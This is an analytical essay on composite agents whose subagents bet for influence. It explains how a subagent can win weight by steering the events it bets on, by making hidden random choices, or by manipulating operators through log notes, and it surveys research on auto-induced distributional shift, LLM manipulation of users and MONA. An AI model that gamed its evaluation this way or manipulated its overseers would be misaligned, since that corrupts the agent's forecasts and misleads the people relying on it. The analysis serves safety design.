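# Subagents that win internal bets by steering the actions they bet on

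## Why subagents would bet for influence, and when the bets work

A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from several subagents, each with its own beliefs and its own share of influence over what the whole does. Examples include a company with quarrelling directors and a program that acts on a blend of many hypotheses about the world. Researchers also call the subagents hypotheses, traders or experts. A composite agent needs a way to decide how much weight to give each subagent when they disagree. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists this among the hard problems under the name "subsystem alignment". The 
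term refers to the problem of how to be one agent without parts that fight each other or the whole.

One proposal for dividing influence among subagents is to let them bet. Each stakes some of its influence on its forecasts, and winners gain influence while losers lose it. Nobody has to know beforehand which subagent understands the world best, because the bets are supposed to reveal it. But a subagent with influence can also act to make its own bets come true. This is called steering, and it lets a subagent gain influence without forecasting any better than its rivals.

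### Why parties that disagree would choose a bet

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a small example in which betting beats every fixed division of influence. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet because each thinks the other is wrong about the color.

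A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the cake whatever its color; if it is below one third, Bob gets the cake; in between, the robot cuts it in half. The weights have to change after the robot sees the cake. Critch and Russell prove that any policy that cannot be improved for one party without a loss to another must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob start at one half each and the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.9, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

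Critch (2017) had derived the result earlier the same year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, with jointly owned machines in mind, such as a couple's household robot or an AI system that two nations deploy together instead of racing each other to build one. Both papers assume that the parties already know each other's opinions and still disagree. Without this assumption, someone might take a rival's willingness to bet as evidence, change their mind and decline.

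### The weight update

The same rule works for any number of subagents and any event:

new weight = old weight × probability the subagent gave to what happened ÷ total

The total is the sum of those products over all the subagents, so the new weights again add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, with the subagents as hypotheses and their weights as the hypotheses' probabilities.

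The same thing happens when traders bet their own money by the Kelly rule. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies this in a market for shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest compound growth over many bets. Staking everything on shares that seem underpriced would maximize expected profit, but a single loss would ruin the trader. At a price m, a Kelly trader who gives the event a higher probability p stakes the fraction (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) of its wealth. If the event happens, each unit staked returns 1 ÷ m, so the trader's total wealth is multiplied by p ÷ m. A trader whose probability is below the price bets against the event, and if the event happens, its wealth shrinks by the same factor, p ÷ m.

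The price settles where the bets for and against balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. That average is the "total" in Bayes' rule, so the two calculations agree exactly.

Suppose subagent A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and subagent B gives it 0.5, and they start with equal weight. The price is 0.65.

| Subagent | Probability of rain | Weight before | Stake | Weight if it rains | Weight if it stays dry |
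|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.214 on rain | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.115 against rain | 0.385 | 0.714 |

It rains, so B's stake of 0.115 passes to A and raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.615. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, as 0.4 ÷ 0.65. If each subagent repeats its forecast the next day, the agent's combined probability of rain is 0.685 rather than 0.65, although neither subagent has changed its mind. Before the rain, each could also regard the bet as a good one, because by its own probabilities its weight should rise to 0.549 on average.

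Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs scattered between 0 and 1, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of one half. The price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred so far, purely because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones. They also proved a bound on the market's loss. A forecaster's loss is the sum, over all rounds, of the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1 ÷ w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the excess is at most 4.6, however long the market runs and whatever events occur.

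The bets shift weight only if the subagents disagree, since a trader whose probability equals the price stakes nothing. This is a practical worry for composite agents built from copies of one language model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a market of 1000 agents running on the same model is equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The tests covered only yes-or-no questions, and one of the question sets concentrates on popular misconceptions, which may have exaggerated how alike the agents are. Even so, a designer who uses copies should probably expect something closer to one opinion than to the combined judgment of a crowd.

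The subagents also have to stake by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that in a mixed market, a Kelly bettor may gain wealth despite forecasting worse than rivals who stake badly. Weight would then partly measure skill at staking. The theory also assumes that traders are price takers, who ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable for one trader among thousands but doubtful for a subagent with half the weight. If A accounts for its report's effect on the price and maximizes the expected logarithm of its weight, its best report in the rain example is about 0.72, although it believes 0.8.

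### Paying for honest forecasts

That last difficulty is an incentive problem, and the standard tool for it in forecasting is a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting its true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Plausible rules can fail this test. One such rule pays the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever occurred. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* uses this "linear" rule as its example of an improper one. A forecaster that believes 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports 0.8, but 0.8 if it reports 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

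The logarithmic score is ln(p), where p is the probability given to what occurred. It is never positive, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. If a subagent believes an event has probability 0.8, its expected score is −0.50 if it reports 0.8 honestly, −0.54 if it reports 0.9, and −0.93 if it reports 0.99. The small gain from exaggerating when the event happens doesn't make up for the larger loss when it doesn't happen.

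The weight update already contains this score. Each round adds ln(p) − ln(m) to the logarithm of a subagent's weight, which is the subagent's logarithmic score minus that of the market price. The distortion in the rain example arises because A's report affects m as well as p. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which extends scoring rules to many forecasters, removes this distortion by having forecasters report in turn and paying each the difference between its own score and that of the report just before it. A forecaster's report therefore can't change the score it is measured against. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that honesty is best for any single report, but a forecaster who will report again may mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later.

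### Bets about what an action would lead to

An agent that has to act needs to forecast what would follow from each action it could take, as well as things like whether it will rain. It can make these forecasts using conditional bets, which count only if the agent takes a stated action. Otherwise, the bettors get their stakes back.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a manager who must hire one of two software developers, say Ines and Jon. The manager wants the project finished on time and opens two markets. One takes bets on whether Ines would finish on time, valid only if she gets the job, and the other does the same for Jon. Suppose the prices settle at 0.7 for Ines and 0.8 for Jon. The manager hires Jon, refunds every bet on Ines, and settles the bets on Jon at the deadline. Nobody learns how Ines would have done, and a subagent that wants an action left untried can exploit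 this gap.

A set of markets like this, one for each available action, is a decision market. The decision rule determines how its final prices are turned into a choice, and here the rule was to take the action with the highest price. Hanson described the arrangement in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and, as *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts, soon began to call it futarchy when applied to government. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a proposed policy becomes law when expected welfare, as estimated by the markets, is clearly higher if the policy passes than if it does not. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that betting filters out people who lack expertise. Those who know they lack it stay out, and those who wrongly think they have it lose money and then stop betting.

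Futarchy becomes a design for a composite agent if actions replace policies and weight replaces money. Conversely, *futarchy fix* treats a working futarchy as an agent and considers whether it would serve the interests of the people living under it. The theory and record of decision markets are therefore useful evidence here. The analogy is limited because a speculator's money affects policy only by moving a price, while a subagent's weight may also count directly when the agent chooses what to do.

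### The assumption that the bettor does not affect the answer

Everything so far assumes that a forecaster can't influence the event being forecast. McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules stated this assumption and applied it to whoever pays for the forecast as well. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's paper as an explicit statement of what most later work leaves unsaid. Some of the strongest examples in favor of betting markets easily satisfy the assumption. Hanson cites orange juice futures, whose prices improve on government weather forecasts for Florida, and orange juice traders can't cause a frost.

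Proper scoring rules lose their main property when a forecast can influence the outcome it describes, as a public prediction about the stock market can. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the highest expected score then generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes once the report is out.

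A composite agent breaks both halves of McCarthy's condition by design. The agent that settles the bets also acts, and its actions change the events its subagents are betting on. The subagents influence those actions through their weight, and they bet to gain a larger share of it. They can therefore affect an outcome in two ways, by reporting a forecast that sways the choice and by using their weight on the choice directly. Oesterheld and colleagues deal only with influence through the forecast.

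Critch and Russell's theorem avoids the problem in two ways. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the robot's observations *given* the robot's actions, so a party gains no weight by predicting what the robot will do. Alice and Bob also settle the robot's policy in advance and don't change it afterward. The paper leaves to future work the case where parties keep some active control after that point, and subagents are always in that position.

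The guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove offers no protection either, because it holds for every sequence of events, including one that a subagent has arranged. A subagent that gives 0.99 to an event and then brings the event about will have a very small loss, and the guarantee is only that the agent's combined forecasts will not do much worse. The weights do not separate that record from predictive merit, which means forecasting better than rivals on questions whose answers the forecaster does not control.

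## How a subagent gains weight by steering what it bets on

A subagent uses its weight to influence which action the agent takes, and that action settles a bet. The subagent wins because it gave the result a higher probability than its rivals did, and the win raises its weight. It then has more influence over the next action, and so a better chance of winning again. The weight update doesn't interrupt this loop because the formula doesn't include who caused the result.

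Whether the loop starts depends on how much control the subagent has at first and how much its rivals know about what it will do. Two examples show the effect of each factor separately. In both, subagents A and B run a household robot that cooks either rice or pasta every evening, and they bet on which it will cook. The choice is trivial, but the weight they win or lose also counts in every other decision the robot makes, such as whether it can safely leave the stove unattended.

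### Case 1: a habit that rivals can foresee

Each evening a lottery decides which subagent chooses dinner, and a subagent's chance of winning the lottery equals its weight. A always chooses rice and forecasts rice at 0.9. B has no preference, so it chooses rice half the time and forecasts 0.5. If A's weight is w, the robot cooks rice with frequency

w + (1 − w) ÷ 2

Each evening of rice multiplies A's odds against B by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, while each evening of pasta multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which cancels the gains from almost three evenings of rice. A's odds therefore hold steady only if the robot cooks rice on about 73% of evenings, which requires A to have a weight of about 0.465. Below this tipping point, A loses weight on average, so it has less control over dinner and loses weight faster. Above it, A gains weight and control in the same way.

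| A's weight | Evenings with rice | Change in A's odds if B forecasts 0.5 | Change in A's odds if B forecasts the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 70% | × 0.93 | × 0.86 |
| 0.465 | 73% | × 1.00 | × 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 80% | × 1.16 | × 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 90% | × 1.44 | × 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | × 1.70 | × 0.96 |

The changes are geometric averages for one evening, so luck matters a good deal near the tipping point. If A and B start with equal weight, there is about a 45% chance that the robot never cooks pasta again and A takes over without a setback. But the robot has a 25% chance of cooking pasta on the first evening, which cuts A's weight to 0.17, well into the region where it tends to keep falling.

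A has no information about dinner that B couldn't work out. When B loses, it is because it keeps forecasting 0.5 even though A's habit has made rice more common than that. The last column shows what happens if B forecasts the true frequency instead, while still choosing rice half the time when it has control. A then never gains weight on average, whatever its current weight, because the logarithmic score is proper. The best A can do is to forecast the true frequency too, in which case neither subagent's weight changes. A may still decide what the robot cooks, but it gains no weight from steering that other subagents foresee.

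This is mildly encouraging for a designer. A composite agent has some protection against this kind of steering if at least one subagent studies the others' habits and has enough weight to matter, but the protection fails when the others have no habits to study.

### Case 2: a coin that only one subagent sees

Suppose now that A chooses dinner every evening regardless of its weight, perhaps because cooking is A's job. A tosses a coin that only it can see to make the choice, then forecasts the result at 0.99. B knows how A chooses and that the coin is fair, so it forecasts 0.5, which is the best anyone could do without seeing the coin.

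A is right every time, so its odds grow by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 each evening. Starting from 1:1, they reach about 4:1 after two evenings, 15:1 after four and 119:1 after seven, which gives A more than 99% of the weight. There is no tipping point, because A controls dinner whether or not it is winning. With that much weight, A can also decide whether to leave the stove unattended, though it may be no better than B at judging that.

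A subagent gains weight faster when it picks at random among more actions. If the robot can cook a hundred dishes and A picks one at random, B can assign each dish a probability of only 0.01, while A assigns 0.99 to the dish it picked. This multiplies A's odds by 99 and raises its weight from half to 99% in a single evening. For this reason, some payment schemes cap what a subagent can earn by causing a rare event.

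B might try to protect itself by watching A's bets and copying its forecast. If the subagents trade until they reach a price, this would leave A with nobody to bet against. But under Hanson's market scoring rule, copying comes too late, because A is rewarded for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.99 no matter who copies it afterward.

### Why selection favors surprises

The coin also makes the robot worse at forecasting its own dinners. Suppose that before A started using it, the robot always cooked rice and both subagents forecast rice at 0.99. Over seven evenings, the logarithmic loss of their combined forecast would be about 0.07. With the coin, it is 0.76. B's own loss is 4.85, while A's is still 0.07. A therefore gains nearly all the weight by using a coin that makes the whole agent's forecasts worse.

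Bayes' rule allows this because it moves weight toward hypotheses that predict better than the others, regardless of how well they all predict together. The difference hardly matters unless hypotheses can influence the events they predict. Suppose a forecasting program is built from many hypotheses, each of which can write notes in a diagnostic log. The program's operators read the log and pay most attention to the hypotheses with the most weight. A hypothesis could use its notes to persuade the operators to adopt more regular habits, which would make them easier to predict. But every hypothesis would then predict them better, so none would gain much weight relative to the others. A hypothesis gains far more if its notes get the operators to do something that only it predicts.

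Similarly, a species can evolve to extinction. A gene that made its carriers give off a poisonous gas could spread if the gas harmed them slightly less than non-carriers, even as the population shrank. Bayes' rule also favors whatever improves a hypothesis's relative position, however much less accurate the hypotheses become as a whole, though it has no counterpart to extinction.

Subagents could steer events even without the log, because the composite agent acts on their forecasts. The process also continues after one steerer has won. Once A holds nearly all the weight, the combined forecast is almost identical to A's own, so A gains almost no more weight from the coin. Another subagent can then make the next large gain if it can bring about events that A doesn't predict. If there is a steady supply of such subagents, the process favors events that are as hard as possible for the agent as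 a whole to predict, but that one of its subagents can predict.

This is the opposite of what a forecaster on its own would gain by influencing events. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, put both pressures into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine built to maximize the accuracy of its forecasts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* classifies the story's problems and looks for real cases. One problem is a push toward predictability, since the machine could reduce its errors by making the world dull and regular, for example under a permanent tyranny. The post's historical example is the permanent surname, which states imposed so that they could find people to tax and conscript. Another problem is a market for surprises, in which anyone who can disrupt events has a reason to bet on an unlikely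 one and then bring it about. The event could be an assassination or, as in the story, flooding the streets with jelly beans.

A designer should expect pressure toward predictability if the agent rewards all its subagents for the accuracy of their combined forecast, and pressure toward surprises if it makes them compete for weight.

The story also describes a danger that doesn't need the loop. A part of the machine that usually supplies useful information can distort some of its answers for its own purposes, because its good answers more than make up for the losses. For example, a subagent that gains 0.1 a day in log-odds through real predictive skill could lose a whole point every ten days on false forecasts meant to sway the agent, and its weight would be no lower than when it started.

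### Whether a subagent has to want to win

An obvious objection to saying that hypotheses try to do things is that, in probability theory, a hypothesis is a set of ways the world might be. It can't act, and it has no stake in its own probability.

The reply is that a working system has to implement its hypotheses, and in a rich enough collection, each may be a piece of code that does more than issue probabilities. Saying that a hypothesis "wants" weight is then shorthand for the effect of selection. Pieces of code that happen to cause events only they predict will gain weight, and most of the influential ones will eventually be of this kind, whether or not any of them represents winning as a goal.

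Random behavior helps a subagent gain weight only if it is connected with the subagent's forecast. Scribbling nonsense in a log wouldn't be enough, because it makes the world harder for everyone to predict, including the subagent. But suppose a subagent picks rice whenever the number of seconds on the clock is even, and uses the same rule to forecast dinner. If its rivals' forecasts don't take the clock into account, it will gain weight just as A did with the coin, even though nobody designed the rule as a strategy and the subagent doesn't represent it as one.

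*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to patterns of behavior inside a trained AI system. It estimates how strongly training favors a pattern by working out what actions the pattern would produce, and then how much influence those actions would give the pattern once the system is in use. One of its examples is a pattern that reaches for trash whenever trash comes into view, which can gain influence even though it has no plans for its own future.

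In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a machine like the one in Demski's story wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes good predictions, but it would need special code to recognize that machine as itself. Demski replied in the comments with the example of a person who keeps asking the machine what they are going to do and often does what it predicts. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the machine learns to repeat them and the person's behavior becomes more regular. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without either of them looking for one.

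Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed to the condition that matters most for a designer, which is whether the system keeps learning from events that its own output has influenced. If it does, selection will favor whatever output makes it look accurate. This can't happen if the system trains only on data that its predictions can't affect and nobody updates it afterward. A composite agent that adjusts weights as it acts is always learning from events it has influenced.

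It is less clear how far this applies to an ordinary neural network. The usual training method gradually adjusts a single model rather than shifting weight among rival models. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network works mainly through a small part of itself that was promising from the start. If so, its parts might compete somewhat as hypotheses do, but both the hypothesis and this inference from it are conjectures. The argument is much stronger for systems that explicitly keep several forecasters and shift influence among them.

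### Learning systems that shifted their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether selection can produce steering in learners meant to be short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

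Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests, each with an intended way to do well and a forbidden one. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step, so the learner can give up some accuracy now to make its task easier later. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately but gains it a full point on the next move. The agent was trained to value only the present reward, so it should never cooperate.

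Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, without changing the measure of performance. Learners in large populations then often failed both tests, and failed more often when copying was more frequent. No individual learner had an incentive to look ahead. The copying favored learners that had happened to give up some performance earlier in a way that made later performance easier, much as the weight update favors a subagent that happens to cause what it predicts.

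Some failures occurred even when the copying took place after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off in the ordinary way. Krueger and colleagues suspected that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to be collecting the benefit when the learners are compared. To check, they ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, without any copying. In three of five runs, the agent settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. A designer therefore can't rule out steering by confirming that every subagent is short-sighted.

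The remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the future easier in one copy had moved to another before it could benefit. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learning, although with small populations and copying at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation works because the benefit goes to a rival, so selection doesn't favor learners that make the future easier. It would not help with the coin in case 2, where A collects on the same evening that it acts.

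Rotation also failed in the researchers' larger experiment, a simulated news service in which seeing a story increased a user's interest in its topic and users drifted away from a service that didn't suit them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster, typically until only one type of user was left. Recommenders below 60% accuracy didn't have this effect, which suggests that only a fairly capable learner can exploit the opportunity. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real readers would change. It does show that selection among learners can enlarge a drift that was already possible.

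Later work has moved to language models and mostly studies single learners. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained chatbots on simulated user feedback. Its results suggest that even if only a very small fraction of users would reward manipulation, training can produce a model that manipulates those users in particular. This is worrying for a composite agent, because a subagent that steers may need only one badly chosen bet among thousands of sound ones to gain weight.

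*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses short-sightedness as a safeguard. The method trains a system to optimize only over a short horizon and leaves judgments about the long run to an overseer, whose approval forms part of the reward. It prevented multi-step schemes that ordinary reinforcement learning picked up, including a stand-in for sensor tampering in a simple grid world. The findings of Krueger and colleagues are a reason for caution about building a composite agent from subagents trained this way. Giving subagents weight according to their results adds a layer of selection on top of the training, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests such a layer brought the forbidden behavior back.

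### Foreseeing the results of one's own plan

A subagent can win a bet on its own actions without cheating. Suppose the kitchen tap leaks and A has worked out how to repair it. A gives the repair a 0.95 chance of success and B gives it 0.5. A takes control, the tap stops leaking, and A's odds rise by a factor of 1.9. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the coin, and A caused the event in both cases. But here the agent has learned that A understands taps, which is worth knowing.

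If every subagent learns beforehand which action the robot will take, A loses its advantage at dinner but keeps it with the tap. Once B knows that the robot is going to cook rice, it forecasts rice as confidently as A does. If B learns that the robot is going to replace the washer in the tap, it is still unsure of the result, and A still forecasts it better. A's advantage at dinner came entirely from information about itself, whereas with the tap A knew what the action would lead to, which would still give it an advantage if B controlled the repair.

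That last condition matters because a description of an action usually leaves room for doing it well or badly. *Real-Life Examples* mentions an investment fund, Third Point, whose manager likes to buy into troubled companies, replace the management and make them profitable again. It also describes an executive who bets against the company and then ruins it, a risk that is part of the reason for rules against insider trading. Both make money from events they cause. Other traders who know the executive will stay in charge are still at a disadvantage, because they don't know what the executive will do. Likewise, a subagent could forecast that a repair will fail and then botch it. To distinguish this from honest pessimism, someone would have to find out how the repair goes without that subagent steering it.

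Research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they predict, has a formula for the distinction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits the average loss of a model θ once it is in use, PR(θ), into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here D(φ) is the pattern of events under φ, the model now in use, and D(θ) is the pattern that results from using θ instead. Learning reduces the first term, which is θ's error in predicting the world as it stands. Steering reduces the bracket, which is the change in θ's error that comes from using θ and so changing the world.

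In Case 1, A's improvement and its lead over B come entirely from steering. When B chooses dinner, the robot cooks rice half the time. A's forecast of 0.9 for rice then has an average loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for B, so A is the worse forecaster. When A chooses dinner, the robot always cooks rice, and A's loss falls to 0.11 while B's stays at 0.69.

A company that wants accurate predictions may not care whether it gets them by predicting better or by steering what it predicts. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm with enough power over its users can lower its risk by steering them toward more predictable behavior, and that the same distinction applies to goals other than accuracy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they bring about. Someone designing a betting scheme does need to care about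 the difference, because the weight a subagent earns by steering is no evidence that the agent should listen to it about anything else.

Separating the terms requires an estimate of what would have happened without the subagent's influence, which records of past events don't directly contain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes changes that come from outside a model, such as an aging patient population, from changes the model causes, such as a triage system altering when patients arrive. Both can happen in the same hospital at once, and the patient numbers alone don't show how much is due to each.

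An auditor who checked only whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, would find no fault with either subagent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs examples in which predictions match the frequencies of outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them. Similarly, B's forecasts of the coin are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish one evening from another. A's forecasts of 0.99 come true every time, so they are, if anything, slightly underconfident.

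Influence on events can also cost a subagent weight when it has done nothing wrong. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen. They regard this as a desirable way for a system to change its own data, because it serves the system's purpose. But a subagent that did the same would lose weight under the update. Suppose A gives a kitchen fire a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. If the robot turns off the stove because of A's warning and there is no fire, A's odds relative to B fall to a fifth of what they were.

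## Deciding what subagents may bet on

Subagent A lost weight because it had bet that there would be a kitchen fire. If it had bet that there would be a fire provided the robot left the stove on, the robot would have refunded the bet after turning the stove off. What a subagent bets on thus affects how much it can gain or lose through the agent's actions. A designer can let subagents bet on the agent's own actions, on what would follow from a given action, or on facts that the agent's actions can't change.

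### Bets on the agent's own actions

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign probabilities to their options. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that they can't, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both start from the idea that a person's probabilities show in the bets they are willing to make. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should be willing to pay up to 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains.

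Spohn argues that a bet on one's own act doesn't express a probability for that act, because only the net gain matters. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers. Suppose a cook prefers pasta but would switch to rice for a gain of more than 4. A bet on rice that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so the cook buys it and makes rice. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but offers a gain of only 2, so the cook turns it down. If the cook's betting expressed a probability for rice, the two bets would be equally attractive.

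In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers a cook who prefers rice to pasta, however slightly, and can buy a bet that pays 1 if the cook makes rice. The cook loses nothing by buying the bet at any price up to 1 and making rice, so the highest acceptable price is 1. If that price is also the cook's probability of making rice, the cook is already certain to make it. Pasta is then no longer a real option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that agents shouldn't assign their options the kind of probability that they use to calculate expected values. They could assign another kind, but Levi thinks it would be useless for deliberation.

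Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that a probability is not a betting rate when the bet interferes with what is being bet on. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less so if a million dollars depended on it. The original confidence was real, even though a bet couldn't measure it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, also conclude that such interference prevents us from reading degrees of belief as betting rates. Hájek adds that people have plenty of evidence about what they will choose, including their past choices and a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

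James Joyce also holds that probabilities for one's own acts are coherent, though hard to measure. They are unusual because a belief about one's own decision can make itself true, so a person's growing confidence that they will decide on rice is evidence that they will. Liu and Price (2019) quote Joyce at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* and argue that the dispute is mostly about words, since the other side uses "intention" for what Joyce counts as a special kind of belief.

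Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. A cook who might still make pasta has good reason not to pay 0.99 for a bet on rice. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi answers that no such doubt arises when buying the bet and making rice is a single option under the cook's control. Levi does allow probabilities for what the cook doesn't control.

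Both sides agree that the price someone would pay for a bet on their own action doesn't measure knowledge the way the price they would pay for a bet on rain does. For a designer, this agreement matters more than the dispute.

### When a subagent only partly controls the action

Levi's answer covers a person with full control and an onlooker with none, but a subagent usually has partial control. Joyce's account of control includes a condition called Efficacy, under which deciding on an act is certain to bring it about. A subagent that shares control doesn't meet this condition. In the dinner lottery, if A has a weight of 0.3 and its rivals pick rice half the time, the probability of rice is 0.65 if A would choose rice and 0.35 if A would choose pasta. A can't guarantee either dinner, but its choice shifts the probability of rice by 0.3, its full weight.

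If A doesn't care what the robot cooks and sees the price before choosing which dish to try for, it can profit at any price. If a share that pays 1 when the robot cooks rice costs 0.5, A can buy it and try for rice, or sell it and try for pasta, and either way it gains 0.15 on average. At any other price, one of the two plans earns more. So A's expected profit per share is always at least half its weight, assuming its own trading doesn't move the price.

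Each side of the dispute has a lesson for this case:

- **Levi:** A can have ordinary probabilities for what its rivals will do, since it doesn't control them. Its bets on dinner mix those forecasts with its own plans, and the price doesn't separate the two.
- **Rabinowicz:** A's doubt about getting its way is reasonable, so it will pay at most 0.65 for rice rather than 1. This makes steering harder to notice, because A's bets look like those of a moderately confident forecaster.
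- **Joyce:** Agents may disregard evidence about what they will do only when the act depends exclusively on their own decision. A therefore has to use evidence to forecast its rivals' part in the choice, and this is the only part on which it can show predictive merit.
- **Hájek:** Groups deliberate, and people often attribute probabilities to them as well. A composite agent can therefore have a useful forecast of its own next action, for example to decide what to buy, but it shouldn't award weight for that forecast.

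Such a forecast could come from a subagent with no say in the action. Liu and Price imagine a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choices from past behavior and supplies the probabilities the owner lacks while deciding. This works as long as the assistant stays out of the decision, but if the agent rewards its forecaster with weight, the forecaster will gain a say in the action.

Rabinowicz also considers bets that people forget as soon as they place them, so that they would have no motive to make the bets come true. A designer could arrange this by hiding a subagent's bets from the part of it that helps choose actions. But this wouldn't stop steering that arises without a motive, as in the clock example.

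A ban on bets about actions also has to cover anything that reveals the action. Hájek gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. A probability for her worrying is then also a probability for his going to Iraq. Likewise, forbidding bets on whether the robot cooks rice is pointless if subagents can still bet on whether there will be less rice in the jar tomorrow.

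### Bets on what follows from an action

A designer can avoid this problem by scoring each forecast only after taking the action as given:

new weight = old weight × probability the subagent gave to the observation, given the action ÷ total

This is Critch's rule for a machine serving parties with different beliefs. Each party's probability for a whole history is the probability of each observation, given the actions so far, multiplied by the probability that the machine's policy would choose each action. All the parties know the policy, so they agree on the action probabilities, which cancel when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Critch writes the remaining part as P(observations | do(actions)), where "do" means that the actions are set from outside rather than predicted.

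Under this rule, A gains no weight from the private coin that won it nearly all the weight at dinner. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) implemented the rule in a simple agent and studied its behavior in a simple environment.

Suppose the robot can spend a free hour each day baking bread or mending clothes. A gives a good loaf a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. If they have equal weight, the combined forecast is 0.7. A good loaf would raise A's weight to 0.643, and a bad one would cut it to 0.167. Averaging these with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.5, A's starting weight. The same is true of any action, so by the agent's own combined forecast, no choice of action is expected to raise any subagent's weight.

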